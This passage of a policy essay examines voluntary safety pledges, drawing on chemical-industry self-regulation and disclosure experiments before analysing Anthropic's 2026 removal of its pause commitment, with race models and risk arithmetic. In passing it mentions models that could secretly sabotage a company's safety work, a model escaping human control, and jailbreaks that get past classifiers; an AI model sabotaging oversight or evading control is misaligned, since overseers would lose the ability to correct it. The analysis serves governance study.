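In the simplest comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were cautious about saying that the programme had done harm, but more confident that it hadn't made members improve faster than other companies.

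The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. A member could truthfully have said that its emissions had fallen sharply since it joined, and an outsider with no data on non-members might have credited the programme. The same problem arises when an AI developer reports falling risk under a revised pledge. Its safeguards may have improved because the whole industry learned to build better ones, and would have improved as much under the old pledge.

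King and Lenox point out some weaknesses in their study. Members might have reported their emissions more fully than other companies did, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Responsible Care might also have helped non-members improve by turning critics' attention towards them. Non-members did start improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about the same pace.

The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply that it had since replaced the codes and added a mandatory security programme that third parties would verify. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King looks back on this work, cites a federal government report that credited the study with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. So a weak voluntary pledge can become stronger, at least when outsiders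 have the data to show that it isn't working. King adds that effective programmes usually have an outside threat, often from government, to discipline their members, and a clear and impartial way to judge compliance.

### Warning the listener

An easier remedy is to disclose a conflict of interest rather than remove it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether disclosure helps in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

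In their best-known experiment, students estimated the value of coins in jars. An early press account, Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, describes 146 students at Carnegie Mellon University who acted as either advisers or estimators for six jars, worth between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers could handle each jar for as long as they liked before advising. Estimators earned more for an accurate guess, while an adviser with a conflict of interest earned more if the estimator guessed too high. The researchers then tested the effect of telling estimators about the adviser's incentive.

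Cain and colleagues found that estimators did not discount the biased advice enough, even when they knew about the conflict of interest. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes two possible reasons. Advisers may feel less obliged to hold back once the listener has been warned, or they may exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect the listener to apply. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments and again found that disclosure can backfire.

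Other researchers have found that disclosure helps under certain conditions. Cain and Banker discuss experiments by Koch and Schmidt in which disclosure reduced bias when listeners later learned the true values and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found a similar benefit when listeners could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In Koch and Schmidt's experiments, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave figures outside it. In Church and Kuang's study, a listener who started the punishment process could be certain that an adviser who had given bad advice would be penalized.

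Cain is defending his own earlier work here, but his point also applies to AI developers. If a developer interprets an unclear test result in its own favour, outsiders cannot prove the interpretation false, and the developer may not know it is biased. Cain and Banker argue that most biased doctors sincerely believe they are putting patients first, and that the doctors' own interests affect their judgement most when the right treatment is uncertain. AI company staff could likewise be sincere and still lean towards the interpretation that lets them launch.

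Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition among AI developers may not offer the same protection, because customers can't check a model's safeguards as easily as they can count coins in a jar.

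Deck and Tracy also summarise the mixed results of American laws that made drug companies disclose their payments to doctors. After Massachusetts passed such a law, doctors there prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. A 2010 federal law had little effect on the average payment, but companies began to pay larger sums to fewer doctors. In states that posted the payments publicly, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

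Disclosure might do more good when advisers can avoid the conflict. Almost all the early experiments tested conflicts that advisers couldn't avoid, according to Carnegie Mellon University. An evaluator who would have to disclose owning shares in an AI developer might decide not to own them. But the developer can't stop profiting from its own models. Its profit motive is also already public, so outsiders would learn little from its disclosure, and the coin-jar results suggest that even people who know about the motive will give the developer's claims too much weight.

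### Rare disasters and few auditors

These studies were possible because someone could eventually find out, or at least estimate, the right answer, as when an engineer measures waste water again ten days later. But nobody can check a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year and a careless developer has a 1 in 100 chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would be only about 1.1 times as likely for the careful developer as for the careless one.

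King and Lenox faced the same problem with chemical accidents, which were too rare to show much about a company's performance, so they used routine emissions instead. Researchers studying AI could likewise count something more frequent, such as the dangerous requests that get past a developer's classifiers in a test. A second team could repeat the test, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings, to check whether the developer had reported the result honestly. But the test would not measure how much the classifiers reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and a developer could become good at passing it without becoming much safer.

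The small number of companies is another obstacle. Duflo and colleagues could compare hundreds of plants, but a trial that split half a dozen frontier developers into two groups could detect only an enormous effect. The researchers also had 42 audit firms in the first year, and a separate set of engineering colleges that never audited the plants in the study and so had no reason to seek their business. With only a handful of qualified AI evaluators, random assignment would keep sending the same few to the same developers. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when the work is complex, as in financial auditing. They note that auditors in a market with few firms may have more reputation to lose, but that recent American experience shows this isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

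Having few companies can also help self-regulation. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Nuclear power, like frontier AI, has few companies, and the worst accidents are rare in both. But regulation limited competition between the nuclear companies, and the institute was backed by a government regulator that could shut plants down. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

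## The main case: Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pause commitment. Outsiders can examine this change more closely than most such changes because both texts are public, the employee who led the rewrite has defended it at length, and critics have argued with him openly.

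### What changed in the text

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is version 2.2 of the policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.0. Both use the term AI Safety Level (ASL) for a numbered set of safeguards. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and had planned ASL-4 as a stricter set for more dangerous models.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
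|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would stop training or withdraw a model if it could not provide the required safeguards | Anthropic would delay a model only in certain competitive situations |
| Security for future models | Protection against theft by states, at the highest AI research threshold | Roughly the same level, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI research thresholds | Two, with a written safety case due at the lower one | One, equal to the old upper one, with no written safety case promised |
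| Who should act | Anthropic, for every safeguard | Anthropic for some safeguards, the whole industry for the more ambitious ones |
| Reporting | Summaries of reports on each model's abilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

In version 2.2, Anthropic set out what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve quicker substitutes that gave the same level of protection, such as blocking certain answers. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic expected it would rarely need to withdraw or delete a model.

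By February 2026 the ASL-3 safeguards had been in place for nine months, so the pause commitment mattered mainly for later thresholds. Anthropic had left ASL-4 largely undefined, but had promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold. It had also pledged in general terms not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Together, these promises implied that Anthropic would stop if it could not work out how to make such a model safe.

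Version 3.0 still contains promises to delay, but they are much narrower and cover only "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

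If Anthropic and two competitors are all close to building a highly capable model, and one of the competitors has weak safeguards, neither promise applies, so Anthropic may go ahead even if its own safeguards fall short. Anthropic also conceded that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that these promises are meant to signal intentions, and that he expects them to do little good or harm.

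Version 2.2 tied the highest AI research threshold to protection that would stop states from stealing a model's weights. Version 3.0 recommends that the industry adopt roughly the same protection, Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the research institute RAND. Anthropic's own plan at that threshold is to complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security. Such projects can fail, so Anthropic could keep this promise without ever reaching Level 4.

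The AI research thresholds changed too. Under version 2.2, a model would reach the lower threshold if it could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case", in which it identified the most pressing risks from models that pursue goals their developers did not intend and explained how it had reduced those risks to acceptable levels.

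The upper threshold concerned the pace of the whole field. Anthropic estimated that effective compute, a measure of training computing power that also counts better methods, grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Two years of that growth in a single year would be roughly a thousandfold increase (35 × 35). Version 3.0 keeps only this threshold. A model could probably replace junior researchers well before it sped up the field that much, so Anthropic can now develop more capable models before it reaches a threshold.

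A new category, high-stakes sabotage, includes some of what the affirmative case would have covered. It concerns models that a company relies on so heavily that they could secretly undermine its later safety work. Anthropic promises to report on this risk and expects to be able to argue strongly that its models won't carry out such sabotage, but it gives no guarantee.

Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the split between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry changes the policy's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts from looser safeguards and will tighten them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

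In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish more. Each Risk Report must assess the overall danger from Anthropic's public models and some that it uses only internally. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because its model adds little to the danger from competitors' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic can miss without breaking the policy. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it cannot reach them.

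Version 3.0 weakened what Anthropic had promised to do about more dangerous models, but it did not in itself make the company's existing models less safe. Anthropic promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, or replace them with others at least as robust, whatever its competitors do. These protections include classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, controls on who can bypass the classifiers, and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses.

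### The escape clause

Anthropic's pledge always had an exception, but it was very narrow at first. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have qualified. The commenter aysja, who criticised the rewrite in a comment on Karnofsky's post, recalls that the first version even ruled out the excuse that other companies' models were already dangerous.

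METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had suggested a wider exception. It developed the idea of responsible scaling policies with Karnofsky in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. As Karnofsky quotes it, METR proposed that a developer could continue if competitors posed unacceptably high risks and the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

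Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, in version 2.0, which no longer required that the competitor be a bad actor or that catastrophe be imminent. Anthropic might now lower its own safeguards if another developer had reached one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

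Readers could easily have missed this. In version 2.2, the clause is in a footnote to a sentence about who approves changes to the policy. In the change log entry for October 2024, Anthropic described eleven changes that it called the most notable, but did not include the broader exception. It also said there that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so someone who read only the change log would have thought the pledge was as firm as before.

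The old pledge was always conditional, and after October 2024 it depended heavily on what competitors did. But Anthropic did not use the escape clause to remove the pledge. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic described the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, and added that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic relied instead on its power to amend the policy. In both versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Unlike the escape clause, this power has no conditions that outsiders could try to check. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish any change before it took effect. Version 3.0 came out on the day it took effect, so the public had little chance to object while the old pledge was still in force. The new version requires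 Anthropic to publish changes only by the day they take effect.

Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) observes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if its models would add little to a danger that a competitor had created. Anthropic can now be the first to cross a threshold, even if that adds a great deal to the danger.

Karnofsky considered keeping the old pledge until Anthropic needed to invoke the clause, and says this would not obviously have been wrong. He decided against it partly because staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans. He also feared that invoking the clause would show other developers that they could drop a pledge as soon as it became inconvenient, without causing alarm. But they may learn much the same lesson from seeing Anthropic drop the pledge before it became binding, when there was even less need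 to explain what had gone wrong.

### What staff had led people to expect

Most people do not read footnotes, so much of the argument is about what Anthropic's staff said. Karnofsky accepts part of the complaint, writing that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause on its own if necessary, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. But he stresses that the company was always free to revise the policy, and says he always saw the original as a first attempt.

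Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He recalls some saying they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. He thought that level of protection was unachievable and expected Anthropic to change the requirement before having to meet it. He says Karnofsky's statements about the policy, by contrast, were reasonable and consistent over time.

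The best written evidence is an older exchange that thezvi reproduces. A critic had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment to pause, and suggested that the critic had not read the policy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger explained that he had been describing its conditions, and had not claimed that they would never change.

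Habryka answers with an analogy. A user worries that a website will pass on private messages, and the owner points to a privacy policy that forbids it. A week later the owner changes the policy, as one of its clauses allows, and passes the messages on. The owner described the policy accurately, but the user would still feel deceived. Habryka's argument is stronger, because the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and a full answer would have mentioned that the company could change the conditions.

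The commenter aysja argues that the promise to pause was the main safety reason for having such policies. In aysja's view, people expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop its commitment to pause if it lacked them. Anthropic therefore broke a meaningful promise that many people had relied on, some of them in choosing their careers, aysja argues. Anthropic had called the policy a "living document", but thezvi agrees that it is misleading to present the removal as a natural development of such a document.

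Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in these claims, but he had seen surprisingly few details of who had promised what, or who had made important decisions because of those promises. He had mostly seen people quote Hubinger. He could not recall encountering such promises himself, though he had been at Anthropic for only about a year. He said he had seen other major projects change almost beyond recognition, and had expected the same of this one.

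Some staff probably presented the policy as binding. Habryka's memories of private conversations would be modest evidence alone, but Hubinger's comments and Karnofsky's admission about the general impression support them. Williams and Freund also conclude that many people took the commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The claim about careers is plausible but less well supported. Anthropic has told investors that many employees joined because of its safety mission, but that mission is much broader than the pause commitment, and aysja's comment names no one who took a job because of the commitment.

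For some critics, this was the second disappointment. Ruben Bloom told thezvi's readers that Anthropic employees reassured him in 2022 that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. When it later did advance the frontier, he says, the RSP became the new reason to trust it. thezvi concedes that Anthropic may never have strictly promised to stay behind the frontier, but says it must have known that many people believed it had.

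Yet several of these critics did not want Anthropic to keep the pause commitment. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still thought the company should be held to account for breaking its word. thezvi gave Anthropic credit for admitting that it would not keep the pledge rather than waiting and quietly ignoring it.

Karnofsky asks people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption that loosening a pledge is bad. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but that policy changes should not be hard in general. This is a fair way to judge whether version 3.0 is safer than version 2.2. But a recruit or a lawmaker can't use it to predict how long version 3.0 will last, and has good reason to consider what happened to version 2.2.

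### GovAI's change of mind

Williams and Freund first reacted to the rewrite rather negatively, mainly because they thought removing the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a promise to pause can expect public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. They doubt that a Risk Report would provoke the same response, even if the company used it to admit that the risk was unacceptably high and defend going ahead anyway.

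After studying the policy more closely, they became more positive. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pledge and paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much danger its own models added. Or it could have dropped the pledge openly, explained why, and offered something else in return. They think this last option was best.

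This list leaves out some possibilities. For example, Anthropic could have kept a pause commitment for a few extreme dangers or required outside agreement before using the escape clause. Williams and Freund themselves suggest promises it could have added with fairly little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of ability.

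They also value what Anthropic offered in return. They say no other frontier developer explains in a structured way why it decided to go ahead with a model, and the Risk Reports cover some models the public cannot use. The Roadmap replaces vague future standards with specific near-term goals. They welcome Anthropic's promise to make a significant effort to match any competitor's clearly better safeguard if the cost is similar, though Anthropic does not promise to delay a model while it does so.

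They changed their minds partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause under the old pledge, and they knew the pledge had an escape clause. Karnofsky is blunter, and does not believe that any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Suppose one outsider had put the chance that Anthropic would honour the pledge at 10%, and another had put it at 80%. Even if the chance of a pause has since fallen to zero, the first would think that little protection had been lost, while the second would think that a great deal had. They could therefore disagree about how much harm the change did even if they agreed about every word of version 3.0.

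Williams and Freund are still worried because Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress, decides what to redact, and must submit to outside review only in narrow circumstances. They also worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on the RSP may now drop their own pause commitments without publishing anything more in return. They think that if Anthropic believes competition prevents it from acting alone, it should press harder for regulation that would bind everyone. They conclude that whether the rewrite does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

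METR had more at stake, because it had promoted the idea of these policies. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Habryka argued that the whole strategy of conditional pledges had failed and had drawn too much talent into organisations such as METR. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, replied that METR exists to keep assessing how dangerous AI systems are, to find problems that companies have missed, and to help governments respond well if they become more willing to act. She thought this purpose had been broadly constant, but allowed that she might have put more emphasis on conditional commitments in the past. The purpose she described does not depend on developers' pledges, and she did not defend the idea that developers will stop when a test shows danger.

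### Anthropic's motives

The case shows that Anthropic could remove the central promise of its policy under rules it had written itself, without claiming that the conditions of its escape clause had been met.

It is much harder to tell why Anthropic used that power. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, long before the company's stock-market listing, so the listing is less likely to have prompted it. But Anthropic was already competing for customers then. Karnofsky writes that declaring a model to be over one of the later thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown. A developer would want to remove such a rule whether it feared losing sales or losing its influence over AI safety.

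Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its co-founders, and one commenter complained that hardly anyone had mentioned the financial interest this gives him in the company's success. But even if he believes every argument he has made for the change, the board members who had to approve it may have had other reasons.

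## Can a weaker pledge lower total risk?

Anthropic and Karnofsky offered four main reasons why dropping the pause commitment might make the world safer. A developer that stops alone could hand the lead to less careful rivals. The threat of a pause could tempt staff to underrate a model's dangers. Staff may work harder towards goals they can reach. And admitting that a pledge won't be kept may do more good than leaving it in place.

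### If one developer stops alone

Anthropic fears that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund think this problem is real. A simple calculation with invented figures shows how large the effect would have to be for a weaker pledge to lower total risk.

Let a be the chance that a developer causes a catastrophe if it continues without adequate safeguards, and b the chance that its rivals cause one. If it continues, the total risk is about a + b. If it pauses, its own risk falls to zero, but its rivals gain customers, staff and influence. Suppose this raises their risk by a fraction k, to b(1 + k). Dropping the pause then lowers total risk only if

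bk > a

If a is 1% and b is 4%, k must exceed 25%, which means the pause would have to increase the danger from the rivals by more than a quarter.

A pause might also persuade others to slow down. Suppose it has a 10% chance of prompting a wider slowdown that halves b, and rivals otherwise react as before. The expected risk after a pause is then 0.9 × 4% × (1 + k) + 0.1 × 2%, which is more than 5% only if k exceeds about 33%. If the chance of a wider slowdown were 30%, k would have to exceed 57%.

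Other changes to the calculation can strengthen the case for continuing. For example, a developer that pauses only until its safeguards are ready may cut its own risk from 1% to 0.5%, rather than to zero. Without any wider slowdown, k then needs to exceed only 12.5%. But a short pause gives rivals less time to pull ahead, so k would probably be smaller too.

The argument depends on k, but no developer appears to have published an estimate of it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky gives reasons to think that k is high and a wider slowdown unlikely. He expects a long "grey zone" in which a developer can neither show that the risk from its models is low nor convince others that it is high. He thinks a company that paused then would look deluded, and its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. Williams and Freund give more weight to the possibility that a pause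 would have been a credible sign of danger and could have prompted action.

One commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that a careful developer stops being careful if it moves as fast as a reckless one to keep up. If dropping the pause leads the developer to take more risks, so that a rises from 1% to 2%, k must exceed 50%.

### How rivals might respond

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model of such a race in "Racing to the precipice" (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each firm's score is its capability plus the amount of safety it skips, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety, a number between 0 and 1, is the chance of avoiding disaster. A firm values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

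Suppose two firms have an enmity of 0.5, and the leader is ahead by 0.25 and chooses its safety level first. If it chooses a level s, the follower can win only with safety below s − 0.25. Winning is worth almost s − 0.25 to the follower, while losing is worth 0.5s, so the follower will try to win whenever s is above 0.5. The leader therefore chooses a level of 0.5 and wins the race, with a 50% risk of disaster.

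Now suppose the leader has pledged full safety and keeps its word. The follower wins with safety just under 0.75. The careful firm has lost the lead to a less careful one, as Anthropic fears, yet the risk of disaster has fallen from 50% to about 25%, because the follower gave up only as much safety as it needed to win. With a lead of 0.4, the pledge instead raises the risk from 20% to about 40%, because the leader would otherwise have raced with a safety of 0.8. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can be fully safe and still win.

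So even in a model designed to show how races erode safety, losing the lead to a less careful rival doesn't always raise total risk. But the example is very simple. With more firms close behind, the follower would have to cut more corners on safety, and real developers don't know exactly how far ahead they are.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that each choose how much computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them wipes out what all three stand to gain. Gan took the starting figures from a published scenario and does not present them as estimates. In the baseline, the developers take 18 months to get through the most dangerous period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise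 their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

If one developer slows down on its own, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each developer keeps whether or not it wins. In the baseline, when one developer slows down a lot, its rivals slow down too, but by less, so k is negative. Even if they didn't react, Gan's formula implies that one developer moving at the common rule's pace would cut the risk from 75% to about 61%. In this model, restraint by one developer helps, but far less than a rule that binds everyone.

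However, Gan's model assumes three equally dangerous developers, so it leaves out the claim that the rivals are less careful. Under that assumption, a is half of b, and a pause would backfire only if k exceeded 50%. A developer that thinks it is much safer than its rivals will calculate a lower threshold, and it has a financial incentive to think so.

Other studies of how competitors react support different predictions. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would hurt every player whoever caused it, so fear of one doesn't affect when each player moves, and they race however large the catastrophe would be. That would make a wider slowdown unlikely. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took account of what their opponent had done in the previous round, and those who were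 behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. If developers behave similarly, a leader that pauses might make its rivals more careful, since they would no longer be behind, but the leader might become less careful once it had lost its lead. However, the behaviour of people playing a simplified game is weak evidence of how companies would act.

A real pause would provide better evidence. Anthropic's six-week training delay, announced in November 2026, is a small test. If rivals brought launches forward, weakened their safeguards or won many of Anthropic's customers because of the delay, k is probably positive. If they carried on as planned, the case for displacement is weaker, though a longer pause might have a larger effect.

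### When every developer makes the same argument

Suppose five developers each carry a 1% risk, and each correctly believes that if it paused alone, the others' combined risk would rise by 30%. Pausing alone would then raise the total from 5% to 5.2%, so all five continue, even if none of them is greedy or dishonest. Yet if they all paused together, the total would fall to zero.

Five developers that cared only about total risk could all stop if each promised to stop on condition that the others did. If the other four stopped, b would be zero and the fifth would have no safety reason to go on. Developers that also want profit face something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing whatever the others do. Gan finds that a voluntary pledge to move at the slower common pace would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. *Against racing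 to AGI* (2025) also describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that this case overlooks how racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, continuing also raises b, an effect that the sum above leaves out.

Karnofsky denies that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. He says some unnamed companies not far behind the leaders would see any unilateral pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He presumably means that these companies don't want a joint pause, so no promise from Anthropic could persuade them to join one. He adds that he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with a high-risk model if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

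If Karnofsky is right about these companies, a conditional promise among developers won't be enough, and only a government could make all of them stop. But his answer is in tension with Anthropic's official one. Williams and Freund describe the company's main justification as a collective action problem, while Karnofsky writes that he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem. He acknowledges that his account of the change differs from the company's, but believes both are honest.

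Another commenter compared the pause commitment to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after a nuclear attack may do no good, but a believable promise to retaliate can prevent the attack. Similarly, a believable promise to pause might have kept the race from reaching a point where pausing looked unwise. But retaliation hurts the attacker, while a pause helps any rival that keeps going. A promise to pause only if others do would give rivals more reason to join.

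Setting a good example works slowly. *Don't rely on a race to the top* notes that Meta published its first safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, and argues that competition over safety must be combined with raising the minimum standard for everyone. Outsiders could test Karnofsky's claim about unwilling rivals by asking each developer whether it would accept a joint pause and let inspectors verify it. A refusal would support his claim, but acceptance would be only weak evidence against it until the developer let the inspectors in.

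### Counting only the added danger

A related argument concerns a instead of k. If a rival's model already offers the same dangerous help with weaker safeguards, a developer can say that its own model's marginal risk, the danger it adds, is almost zero. If a is close to zero, even a very small k justifies going ahead.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found such reasoning, stated or implied, in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks then published: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI attached the clearest conditions. Before loosening its safeguards, it must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger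 than the rival's.

Meta built the comparison into its highest threshold, which a model crosses only if the harm could not happen without that particular model. Taken literally, this means that neither of two equally dangerous models would cross the threshold, because the harm could happen with the other one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

The reasoning works best for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from one model, a second model with the same abilities may add little. But Williams and colleagues point out that this requires the terrorist to know about the first model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing useful from combining the two. They doubt that these conditions generally hold. For example, a terrorist may have heard only of the more famous model.

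The reasoning is even weaker for accidents. If a model sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second model with the same flaw exposes more people to it. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing both carries roughly twice the risk of releasing one.

Developers also have trouble making the comparison because they see little of their rivals' safeguards and can barely judge their own. None of the frameworks explains how to handle this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models whose weights anyone can download, likewise notes that most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with what is already available.

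Even accurate comparisons could let risk build up. If each of ten decisions raises total risk by 5%, an increase that might seem small each time, the total ends up 63% higher. Williams and colleagues also warn that the least responsible developer could set the standard for the rest. They observe that an aircraft manufacturer would struggle to persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures on the grounds that a competitor's planes had killed more people.

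An outsider could check a developer's claim of low marginal risk by giving its model and a rival's the same dangerous tasks and comparing how much each one helps. This is feasible, since developers have occasionally worked together on evaluations. Until someone runs that comparison on the two models, the developer's claim that its model adds little risk is mostly a guess about a rival product it cannot inspect.

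### A trigger that distorts the measurement

Karnofsky's second argument is that the threat of a pause created enormous pressure inside Anthropic to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but says he felt the pressure himself. His account is more believable because it is first-hand and somewhat embarrassing to the company, although it also supports the change he wanted.

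The commenter aysja argued instead that if Anthropic could not trust itself to measure danger when a bad result would cost it money, there was reason to doubt that it could govern itself. Aysja added that removing the pause would not remove the pressure, because the conflict between commercial success and safety would grow as models became more powerful. Karnofsky replied that he meant ordinary psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives. He argued that staff can write more honestly about risk when a bad finding doesn't automatically force a pause.

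That is plausible, but an honest finding protects people only if someone acts on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is too dangerous. Under the old policy, staff would admit this 40% of the time and the company would then pause 80% of the time, protecting people in 32% of cases. Under the new policy, staff would admit it 90% of the time, so the policy would do better only if an admission led to equally effective action more than about 36% of the time. thezvi points out that in most cases the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can decide to go ahead whatever a Risk Report concludes.

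Discretion also shifts the pressure to launch onto the company's judgement of its own safety arguments. Anthropic now relies heavily on having a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and thezvi objects that Anthropic itself decides whether its argument is strong. Someone who badly wants to launch can usually find an argument that convinces them. The old thresholds left room for judgement too, but they made it easier to see when the company had changed its standard.

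Biased measurement can be corrected without dropping the consequence. The Gujarat reforms made auditors' reports more accurate while the regulator kept its power to penalise polluting plants. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and let an independent body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky objects to requiring outside review on the grounds that suitable reviewers are scarce and that Anthropic would have little recourse against an unreasonable one. Those may be good reasons to begin cautiously, but they don't show that the company had to choose between biased measurement and no pause commitment.

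Outside evaluators could test the argument by judging the same models as Anthropic, including some from before the rewrite. If Anthropic's judgements were more favourable than the evaluators' before February 2026 and closer to them afterwards, Karnofsky was probably right about the distortion. If the gap stayed the same, removing the pause did little to make Anthropic's judgements more honest.

### Goals within reach

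Karnofsky also argues that companies get more done when their goals are ambitious but achievable. His best example is Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model give answers it should refuse. To protect against biological and chemical misuse, staff had to build classifiers, run them cheaply, handle complaints from customers the classifiers wrongly blocked, and get companies that resell Claude to use the classifiers too. Many of those involved had other priorities. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached its current level of protection without something very like the RSP.

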